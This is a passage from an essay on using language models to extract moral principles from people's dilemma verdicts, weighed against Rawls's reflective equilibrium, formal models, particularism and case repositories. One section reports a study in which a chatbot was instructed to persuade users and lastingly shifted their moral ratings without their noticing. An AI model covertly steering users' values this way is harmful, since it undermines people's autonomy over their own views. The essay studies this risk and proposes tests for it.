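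ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, and people judged only one case, immediately after reading it. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a current chatbot or whether the effect would last. It still suggests that showing people a principle before asking for their judgment can distort a test of that principle. If a tool displays the principle "no using" and then asks about the footbridge case, the display may itself lead people to agree, and the tool would wrongly count that agreement as a correct prediction.

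This could have happened to some extent in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, where people in the two feedback groups read statements about themselves after each choice. Someone who had just affirmed that she prioritised privacy may have favoured the more private action in the next choice. The corrected model would then predict her better partly because she had changed. The researchers could look for this by checking whether choices in the feedback groups became more consistent with the affirmed statements over the session.

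Some influence may last for weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with chatbots. One chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency about acts a person had rated above 5 and for strictness about those rated below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 about two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had given low ratings, the average of those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

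Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, in which high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when people repeat a question, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The stable ratings in the neutral condition don't rule it out, because they averaged about 5.5, near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls could cancel out. Their chatbot tried to persuade people, while an extraction tool would only display a principle. But participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that people may not notice when something has influenced them.

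### Separating recognition, correction and change

An experiment could distinguish the three outcomes by collecting people's verdicts before and after they see a principle, and by showing some of them another person's principle. Each participant would first judge 60 dilemmas. A model would extract a principle from 40 of these verdicts, and the researchers would hold back the other 20. A week later, the researchers would randomly assign each participant to read their own principle, one extracted from another participant's verdicts, or none. Those given a principle would see the same introduction whether or not it was their own, say how well the principle described them, and edit it if they wished. Two weeks after that, everyone would judge 20 new dilemmas.

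The stranger's principle should be as specific as the person's own but imply different verdicts in many of the held-back and new dilemmas. Otherwise, the person could accept both principles, and their later verdicts would not show which had influenced them. The two sets of dilemmas should also contain similar cases, so that a change in verdicts doesn't just reflect a change in the questions.

| Outcome | Response to the principle | Held-back verdicts | New verdicts |
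|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises it | accepts her own more readily than a stranger's | fit the principle well | fit it about as well as before |
| She corrects it | edits it | fit her version better than the original | fit her version about as well as before |
| She changes to fit it | accepts it, even if it is a stranger's | fit it less well | fit it better than before |

Suppose 85 percent of people accept the principle inferred from their own choices, and 70 percent accept one inferred from a stranger's. The 15-point gap is the evidence that people recognised something about themselves, since most of those who accepted their own principle would probably have accepted a stranger's too. A researcher who tested only people's own principles would miss this gap and might be too impressed by the 85 percent.

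The group that reads no principle would show how much verdicts drift without one. Suppose people's held-back verdicts agree with a stranger's principle 30 percent of the time, and that in the new dilemmas agreement is 32 percent among people who read nothing and 44 percent among those who read the stranger's principle. Reading it would then have raised agreement by 12 percentage points. With 150 people in each group, the standard error of that estimate would be about two points if everyone responded to a similar degree.

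An edit to a principle can correct the model's description of someone's views or reflect a change in those views, and the held-back verdicts help to tell which. If the woman adds an exception for levers and the new version fits her old verdicts better, she has corrected the description. If she makes the principle stricter, and it fits her old verdicts worse but her new ones better, she has probably changed her mind.

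If a person changes her mind after seeing principles inferred from her choices, that need not be a failure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbots can disempower their users, uses a coding scheme that separates inappropriate adoption of an AI's values from two harmless outcomes. In one, the user discovers values she already held. In the other, she thinks a new view through, integrates it and feels that it represents her, even though her position has changed.

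Counting how many verdicts change after people see a principle can't show whether they thought it over or simply deferred to it, because both would move their answers in the same direction. Researchers could test this by giving half of the readers a good argument for the principle and the other half a poor one. If the poor argument changed people's answers just as much, deference would be the more likely explanation.

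## What extraction contributes to reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described something close to principle extraction in 1951, twenty years before he set out reflective equilibrium in full. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he imagined competent judges who have decided a set of moral cases by intuition. Principles "explicate" those decisions if any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts.

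Inverse Constitutional AI has almost the same goal, except that a language model applies the principles and some mismatches are acceptable. Rawls also preferred short lists of principles in ordinary language, since a separate principle for each case would be useless. He thought there was no mechanical method for discovering the principles. Language models have partly changed that, because they can generate hundreds of candidates in an afternoon.

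Rawls was much stricter than today's researchers about which verdicts to use. Besides meeting the conditions he later kept for considered judgments, his judges must have normal intelligence, try to allow for their own biases, and be able to imagine each party's interests as if they were their own. Other competent judges must mostly decide similar cases the same way. The case must be a real conflict in which everyone concerned has had a chance to give their side. None of the woman's trolley verdicts would qualify, because the cases are hypothetical. The Reddit conflicts that Russo and colleagues collected are real, but readers usually hear only one side.

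Rawls also required that judges not reach their verdicts by consciously applying ethical principles, because a verdict that came from a principle can't be used to test that principle. This is a problem for data from annotators who follow written guidelines. If annotators follow a guideline to prefer harmless replies, and a language model extracts "choose the more harmless reply" from their choices, the model may only have recovered the guideline.

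For Rawls, matching the verdicts was only one of four reasons to accept a principle. Competent people should also come to accept it after open criticism and discussion. It should settle questions that currently divide them, such as when punishment is justified, in a way that nearly all of them find reasonable. And when it conflicts with their judgments, they should sometimes keep the principle and revise the judgments. Rawls's example was the rule that nobody should be condemned for a trait they would have had whatever they chose. People often blame others in ways that break this rule, but they frequently withdraw the blame when someone points out the conflict.

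Extraction provides evidence only of how well a principle matches people's verdicts. Predicting held-out judgments doesn't settle new questions, because people have already given those judgments and the principle only has to reproduce them. Fitting a group's pooled choices also doesn't show that its members would all accept the principle after discussion. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found that the members seldom converged on a small number of equilibria.

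### Describing an outlook or deciding what to believe

T. M. Scanlon (2003) distinguished a descriptive reading of reflective equilibrium, on which its purpose is to characterise the moral outlook that a person or group already has, from a deliberative reading, on which it is a method for deciding what to believe. Rawls's remarks support both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology", but he also thought it might radically change someone's sense of justice. Scanlon regarded the deliberative reading as more fundamental.

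A conflict between a principle and a judgment means something different on each reading. If the woman wants a description of her outlook, a principle that contradicts a verdict she firmly holds is a mistake in the description, and it gives her no reason to change the verdict. If she is deciding what to believe, she may have good reason to keep the principle and change the verdict.

Extraction serves the descriptive reading of reflective equilibrium, because it takes a person's verdicts as given. It can still help her deliberate, since an outlook is hard to examine until someone has put it into words. But a tool for deliberation should also show her principles that fit her verdicts badly, and a method that ranks principles by fit will discard those.

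Even as a description, an explication in Rawls's sense is incomplete. Rawls said that the actual causes of the judges' verdicts were irrelevant to it, so "no using" and "no hands" would be equally good explications of any verdicts that fit both.

### A formal model of the process

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a mathematical model. A person's position consists of her commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. All the sentences come from a fixed pool with known logical relations between them. The model gives each position a score,

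Z = α_A A + α_S S + α_F F,

where the three weights α add up to 1 and the other terms measure the following:

- Account (A) is how closely the theory's implications match her current commitments.
- Systematicity (S) is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications.
- Faithfulness (F) is how far she has kept her initial commitments.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a penalty. For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1 to a total, and each implication on which she has no view adds 0.3. For faithfulness, each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed adds 1, and new commitments add nothing. In both cases, x is the total divided by the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies,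 including the principles.

The person first chooses the theory that scores highest with her current commitments. She then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score highest with it. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The table compares this process with Inverse Constitutional AI.

| Part of the model | Nearest equivalent in extraction |
|---|---|
| Account | agreement with the recorded choices |
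| Systematicity | the limit on the number of principles |
| Faithfulness | always perfect, because the recorded choices never change |
| Choosing a theory | proposing, testing and ranking principles |
| Revising commitments | none |

Agreement with recorded choices only approximately matches account. The model slightly penalizes a theory for implications the person has not considered, but agreement with recorded choices does not count them. A sweeping principle can therefore score well in extraction even if the person would be appalled by its consequences outside the dataset.

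One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples shows how adjusting judgments to a theory, the step missing from extraction, can lead to a different theory. A woman accepts five judgments, numbered 1 to 5, and there are two possible principles. Principle A implies 1, 2 and 3 but contradicts 4, while principle B implies 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 2. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the best initial theory is B together with judgment 1, which serves as a principle of its own. An extraction method would stop there. In the model, the woman then adjusts her judgments to the theory by accepting B and reversing judgment 2. The theory now fits her judgments so well that she can simplify it by dropping judgment 1 as a principle, and she then gives up judgment 1 altogether. She ends with B alone, which was not the best theory for her initial judgments.

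She could just as well have ended with A. At the start, A with judgment 5 scores the same as B with judgment 1, and the computer picks between them at random. The model therefore has its own form of underdetermination, in which two people with the same judgments and standards can reach opposite conclusions.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. It ended at a position with the highest possible score in 95 percent of the runs, and in 88 percent when they varied the weights at random. This shows that going back and forth usually works by the model's own standard, but it doesn't show that the resulting moral views are true.

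Constitutional AI and extraction have opposite limitations. As *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* points out, developers use fixed principles to change a chatbot's answers, but the answers don't lead to changes in the principles. Extraction changes the principles and leaves the judgments alone. Alternating between the two would look more like reflective equilibrium, but it would change the chatbot's judgments without the people whose choices supplied the principles reconsidering anything.

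### When a principle fits 18 verdicts out of 20

Suppose the woman has now judged 20 dilemmas, and "no using" matches her judgment in 18. The other two are the trapdoor case and the loop case, in which the man's body stops the trolley on a side track that leads back to the five. "No using" implies that both acts are wrong, but she called both permissible. Those two judgments could be slips, exceptions that the principle should include, or moral mistakes.

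If the two answers are slips, she was tired or misread the story and would answer differently if asked again, so the principle should stay as it is. Slips are quite plausible here, because someone who follows a principle except for random slips one time in ten will make at least two slips in 20 dilemmas about 61 percent of the time.

If the two misfits are exceptions, she thinks it is sometimes permissible to use a person, so her verdicts were right by her own standards and the extracted principle was too broad. Nobody pushes the victim in either case, so she might amend the principle to "do not use a person by pushing him".

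If both verdicts are moral mistakes, she should give them up even though she holds them firmly. Perhaps pulling a lever made the killing feel less serious, and she decides on reflection that this is no excuse. She then keeps the principle and changes her verdicts. Rawls hoped that people could find the source of such an error, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, though he didn't think this was essential.

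| The misfits are | Principle | Two verdicts | Likely verdicts on similar new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| slips | stays the same | set aside | mostly "wrong" |
| exceptions | gains a condition | stay the same | mostly "permissible" |
| moral mistakes | stays the same | become "wrong" | "permissible" until she changes her mind |

The fit score is 90 percent in all three situations, so it doesn't help her distinguish them. It won't help afterwards either, because the principle will agree perfectly with the remaining or revised verdicts whichever conclusion she reaches.

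Information that the score leaves out can help her identify slips. She could judge the two dilemmas again a week later, or look at which verdicts failed to fit. If the trapdoor and the loop are the only two cases in which someone uses the victim without pushing him, two random slips would fall on exactly those cases only once in 190 times. This is some evidence against slips, but it is weaker than it seems, because anyone who looks hard enough can find something that any two stories share and the other 18 lack.

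It is much harder to tell an exception from a moral mistake. Both produce the same pattern of answers, even when the questions are repeated, and either way we would expect her to approve of the next lever case, so collecting more verdicts can't settle the question. She needs arguments to decide whether it matters morally that nobody pushes the victim.

The formal model gives the same result. The pool contains a verdict on each dilemma and the principle "no using", 21 sentences in all. If she accepts the principle, she can change neither, one or both of the verdicts that conflict with it. The table shows the total score for each option with Beisbart and colleagues' weights, and with the weights for account and faithfulness swapped.

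| What she does | Account 0.35, faithfulness 0.1 | Account 0.1, faithfulness 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both verdicts | 0.9968 | 0.9991 |
| Changes one | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| Changes both | 0.9991 | 0.9968 |

With the original weights, she should change both verdicts. With the weights swapped, keeping both scores highest, but it isn't an equilibrium because the model also requires her theory and commitments to be consistent. Her 20 answers don't determine which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, they depend on the topic, or each person may choose them.

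If the amended principle, "do not use a person by pushing him", is added to the pool, it gets a perfect score whatever the weights, because it implies all 20 of her verdicts. The model counts principles but ignores how complicated each one is, so an exception inside a principle doesn't lower the score. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving overly complicated principles out of the pool, but then whoever draws up the pool decides whether the exception is acceptable before the model runs. Someone also has to deal with slips in advance, because the basic model treats all initial commitments as equally firm. They can either remove the slips or extend the model to give doubtful verdicts less weight.

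### Whether the method entrenches prejudice

Peter Singer has objected since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium gives our moral judgments too much influence. They may come from abandoned religious beliefs, distorted attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. A principle that fits such judgments would only organise our prejudices and make them look respectable.

Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium can use Singer's own argument. If evolution explains the woman's horror at the footbridge, and she concludes that the horror is no guide to right and wrong, she can exclude that verdict at the start or revise it later. Singer objects that a method that can absorb any criticism of itself is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge of emptiness but points out that the method still forbids anyone from declaring in advance that one class of judgments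 is beyond question or that another class doesn't count.

Extraction alone does not provide this defence. Rejecting a judgment because of its origin requires a theory of where judgments come from, and a method based only on choices doesn't include one. Suppose that participants in a study consistently save people of high social status. A principle that favours saving high-status people will fit these choices very well, but a closer fit means that it reproduces the participants' prejudice more faithfully.

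Extraction can make a prejudice easier to reject. Someone who has made fifty separate choices may not notice that status influenced them, but she will probably reject the principle "save the person of higher status". But if a language model describes the same pattern as "favour people who contribute to their community", she could accept it. Researchers should therefore test flattering principles on pairs of cases that differ only in status.

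Reflection may not remove the bias even when someone knows how to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Telling the woman to think harder about her verdicts is therefore a weak remedy, but she would have something specific to correct if she were told that the order of the dilemmas shifted them.

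She also needs support for her principle that doesn't come from the same verdicts, which the philosopher Norman Daniels called the independence constraint. Suppose she asks a language model to explain why "no using" is right, and it infers from her 20 verdicts that she believes in human dignity. The belief in dignity has no support beyond the verdicts that already supported "no using", though she may feel that it gives her a deeper justification. An argument about consent or responsibility that she finds convincing for other reasons would add support.

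### Whether moral thinking needs principles

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that moral thinking doesn't depend on principles. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back, but if I learn that you stole it from the library, I no longer have that reason. Dancy doesn't think a longer principle that included this exception would capture what a sensible person understands, because another case can always change how the features matter.

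If Dancy is right, we should expect the two misfits, because "no using" is only a rough summary of 18 cases and no amendment will make it a reliable guide to the next one. Evidence that considerations interact, as personal force and intention seem to, gives his view some support.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have replied that reasons can depend on context in a principled way. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" is still a principle, and it explains why the theft makes a difference. Whether the list of such conditions ever ends is partly an empirical question for one person's judgments. If a short constitution kept predicting the woman's verdicts in new kinds of cases, that would be evidence that her judgments follow a fairly simple pattern. A particularist could accept this and still deny that morality itself follows such a pattern.

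Extraction could be useful even to a particularist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of reflective equilibrium without principles, in which a person only has to bring her judgments into line with each other. The woman could use "no using" to find two verdicts that seem to conflict, think about how the cases differ, and then discard the principle.

Selim Berker raised a different problem in 2019. He argued that moral principles don't explain why particular acts are right or wrong. The principle that using people as means is wrong might only state that every possible act of using someone is wrong. That describes a pattern, and a pattern doesn't explain why its instances are as they are. Alternatively, the principle might state that such acts are wrong because they use someone. But then the using is what makes pushing the man wrong, and the principle isn't a further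 part of the explanation. Berker thinks that adding it would make the explanation circular.

Some philosophers disagree, because they think moral principles govern acts somewhat as laws of nature govern events, so a full explanation has to include them. The dispute matters for extraction even if we leave it unsettled. Even if "no using" is true, the woman shouldn't treat it as what makes her footbridge verdict correct. At most, it points to the feature that does. Berker's argument is about why acts are wrong, which is a separate question from why she judged them wrong.

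A principle can fit the woman's verdicts without correctly stating the pattern in them. Beisbart and colleagues count a theory as accounting for a judgment if it implies the judgment, but they acknowledge that this may be too generous, because explanation seems to require more. A principle that listed the footbridge, the surgeon and every other act she condemned would imply all her negative verdicts without explaining any of them. Beisbart and colleagues suggest banning artificial predicates like "grue" from the pool, or requiring principles to be suitably general. A better prompt for the discoverer might therefore ask for a rule that fits, and also ask which feature of each act makes it wrong and why that feature should matter. The woman could then assess the reason directly.

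### Keeping the cases as precedents

A developer who doubts that principles can capture people's judgments could keep the cases and use them as courts use precedents. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for AI policy. The process starts with questions that people have asked online. Experts identify the facts that would change how a chatbot should respond, and a language model changes those facts to write variations on each question. Members of the public then judge which kinds of response are appropriate, and a chatbot can consult the judged cases when responding to a new one.

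Feng and colleagues tried the early steps with legal advice. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who chose between types of response ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer with specific facts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played the games and whether the advertisers also collected data. A language model used the point about advertisers to write three versions of the question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. The public's part of the process was still a proposal, so the paper doesn't show that a chatbot would behave better with the precedents.

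The woman's 20 verdicts could form a small repository of this kind. It would keep every verdict instead of a summary, and the trapdoor and loop verdicts would count as much as the other 18. But the verdicts might not be enough to decide a new case, such as one where she can press a button to release a spring that throws the man in front of the trolley. This case resembles the footbridge because something shoves him, and it resembles the trapdoor because she operates a device. Her verdicts on those two cases are opposite, and they don't settle which resemblance matters.

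Caputo (2026) makes this objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. In Feng and colleagues' process, experts choose which dimensions matter, which excludes everyone else's view. If a language model chooses instead, the comparison still depends on some standard of relevance, but nobody has written it down. The woman can at least read and reject a written standard such as "No using."

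Caputo finds a matching weakness in principles. A model that must be "just" or "good for humanity" has to interpret those words, and its developers can't easily predict how it will apply them to new cases. He therefore recommends combining principles with cases. People would choose principles together, a language model would write borderline cases for each principle, and people would judge whether each case was a proper application. People who started from different principles would sometimes agree on a case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Caputo thinks such agreements could guide a model without anyone settling the underlying dispute.

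The same combination would suit one person. The woman could record "no using" together with the trapdoor and loop cases, marked as decisions that go against it. When the spring case came up, she would see both the principle and the reason to doubt it. Her contrary decisions could still be wrong, so she would need to be willing to overrule them, as courts sometimes overrule a precedent they think an earlier court got wrong.

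### Candidates for a person to test

Rawls called his 1951 procedure a heuristic device, meaning an aid to finding reasonable principles. Extracted principles can similarly help someone working towards reflective equilibrium. A language model can suggest more rival principles than she would think of alone and quickly find the verdicts that conflict with each one, though it can't suggest every plausible principle.

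A tool designed for this purpose would differ from the present methods in several ways. It would show her a few principles instead of only the highest-scoring one, including some that fit poorly but that thoughtful people defend. Next to each principle, it would list the verdicts that don't fit and ask her whether they were slips, exceptions or mistakes, with the option to answer that she doesn't know. It would present new dilemmas before the principles, since people tend to go along with statements they have just read. It would also keep her original verdicts, so that she could later see which she had changed and why.

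Suppose extraction shows her two principles, "no using", which fits 18 of her 20 verdicts, and "fewest deaths", which fits 11. She reads the arguments for both, decides that her aversion to pushing and using people was understandable but a poor reason to let four more people die, and adopts "fewest deaths". Extraction still helped by showing her what she had believed and which nine verdicts she would have to give up.
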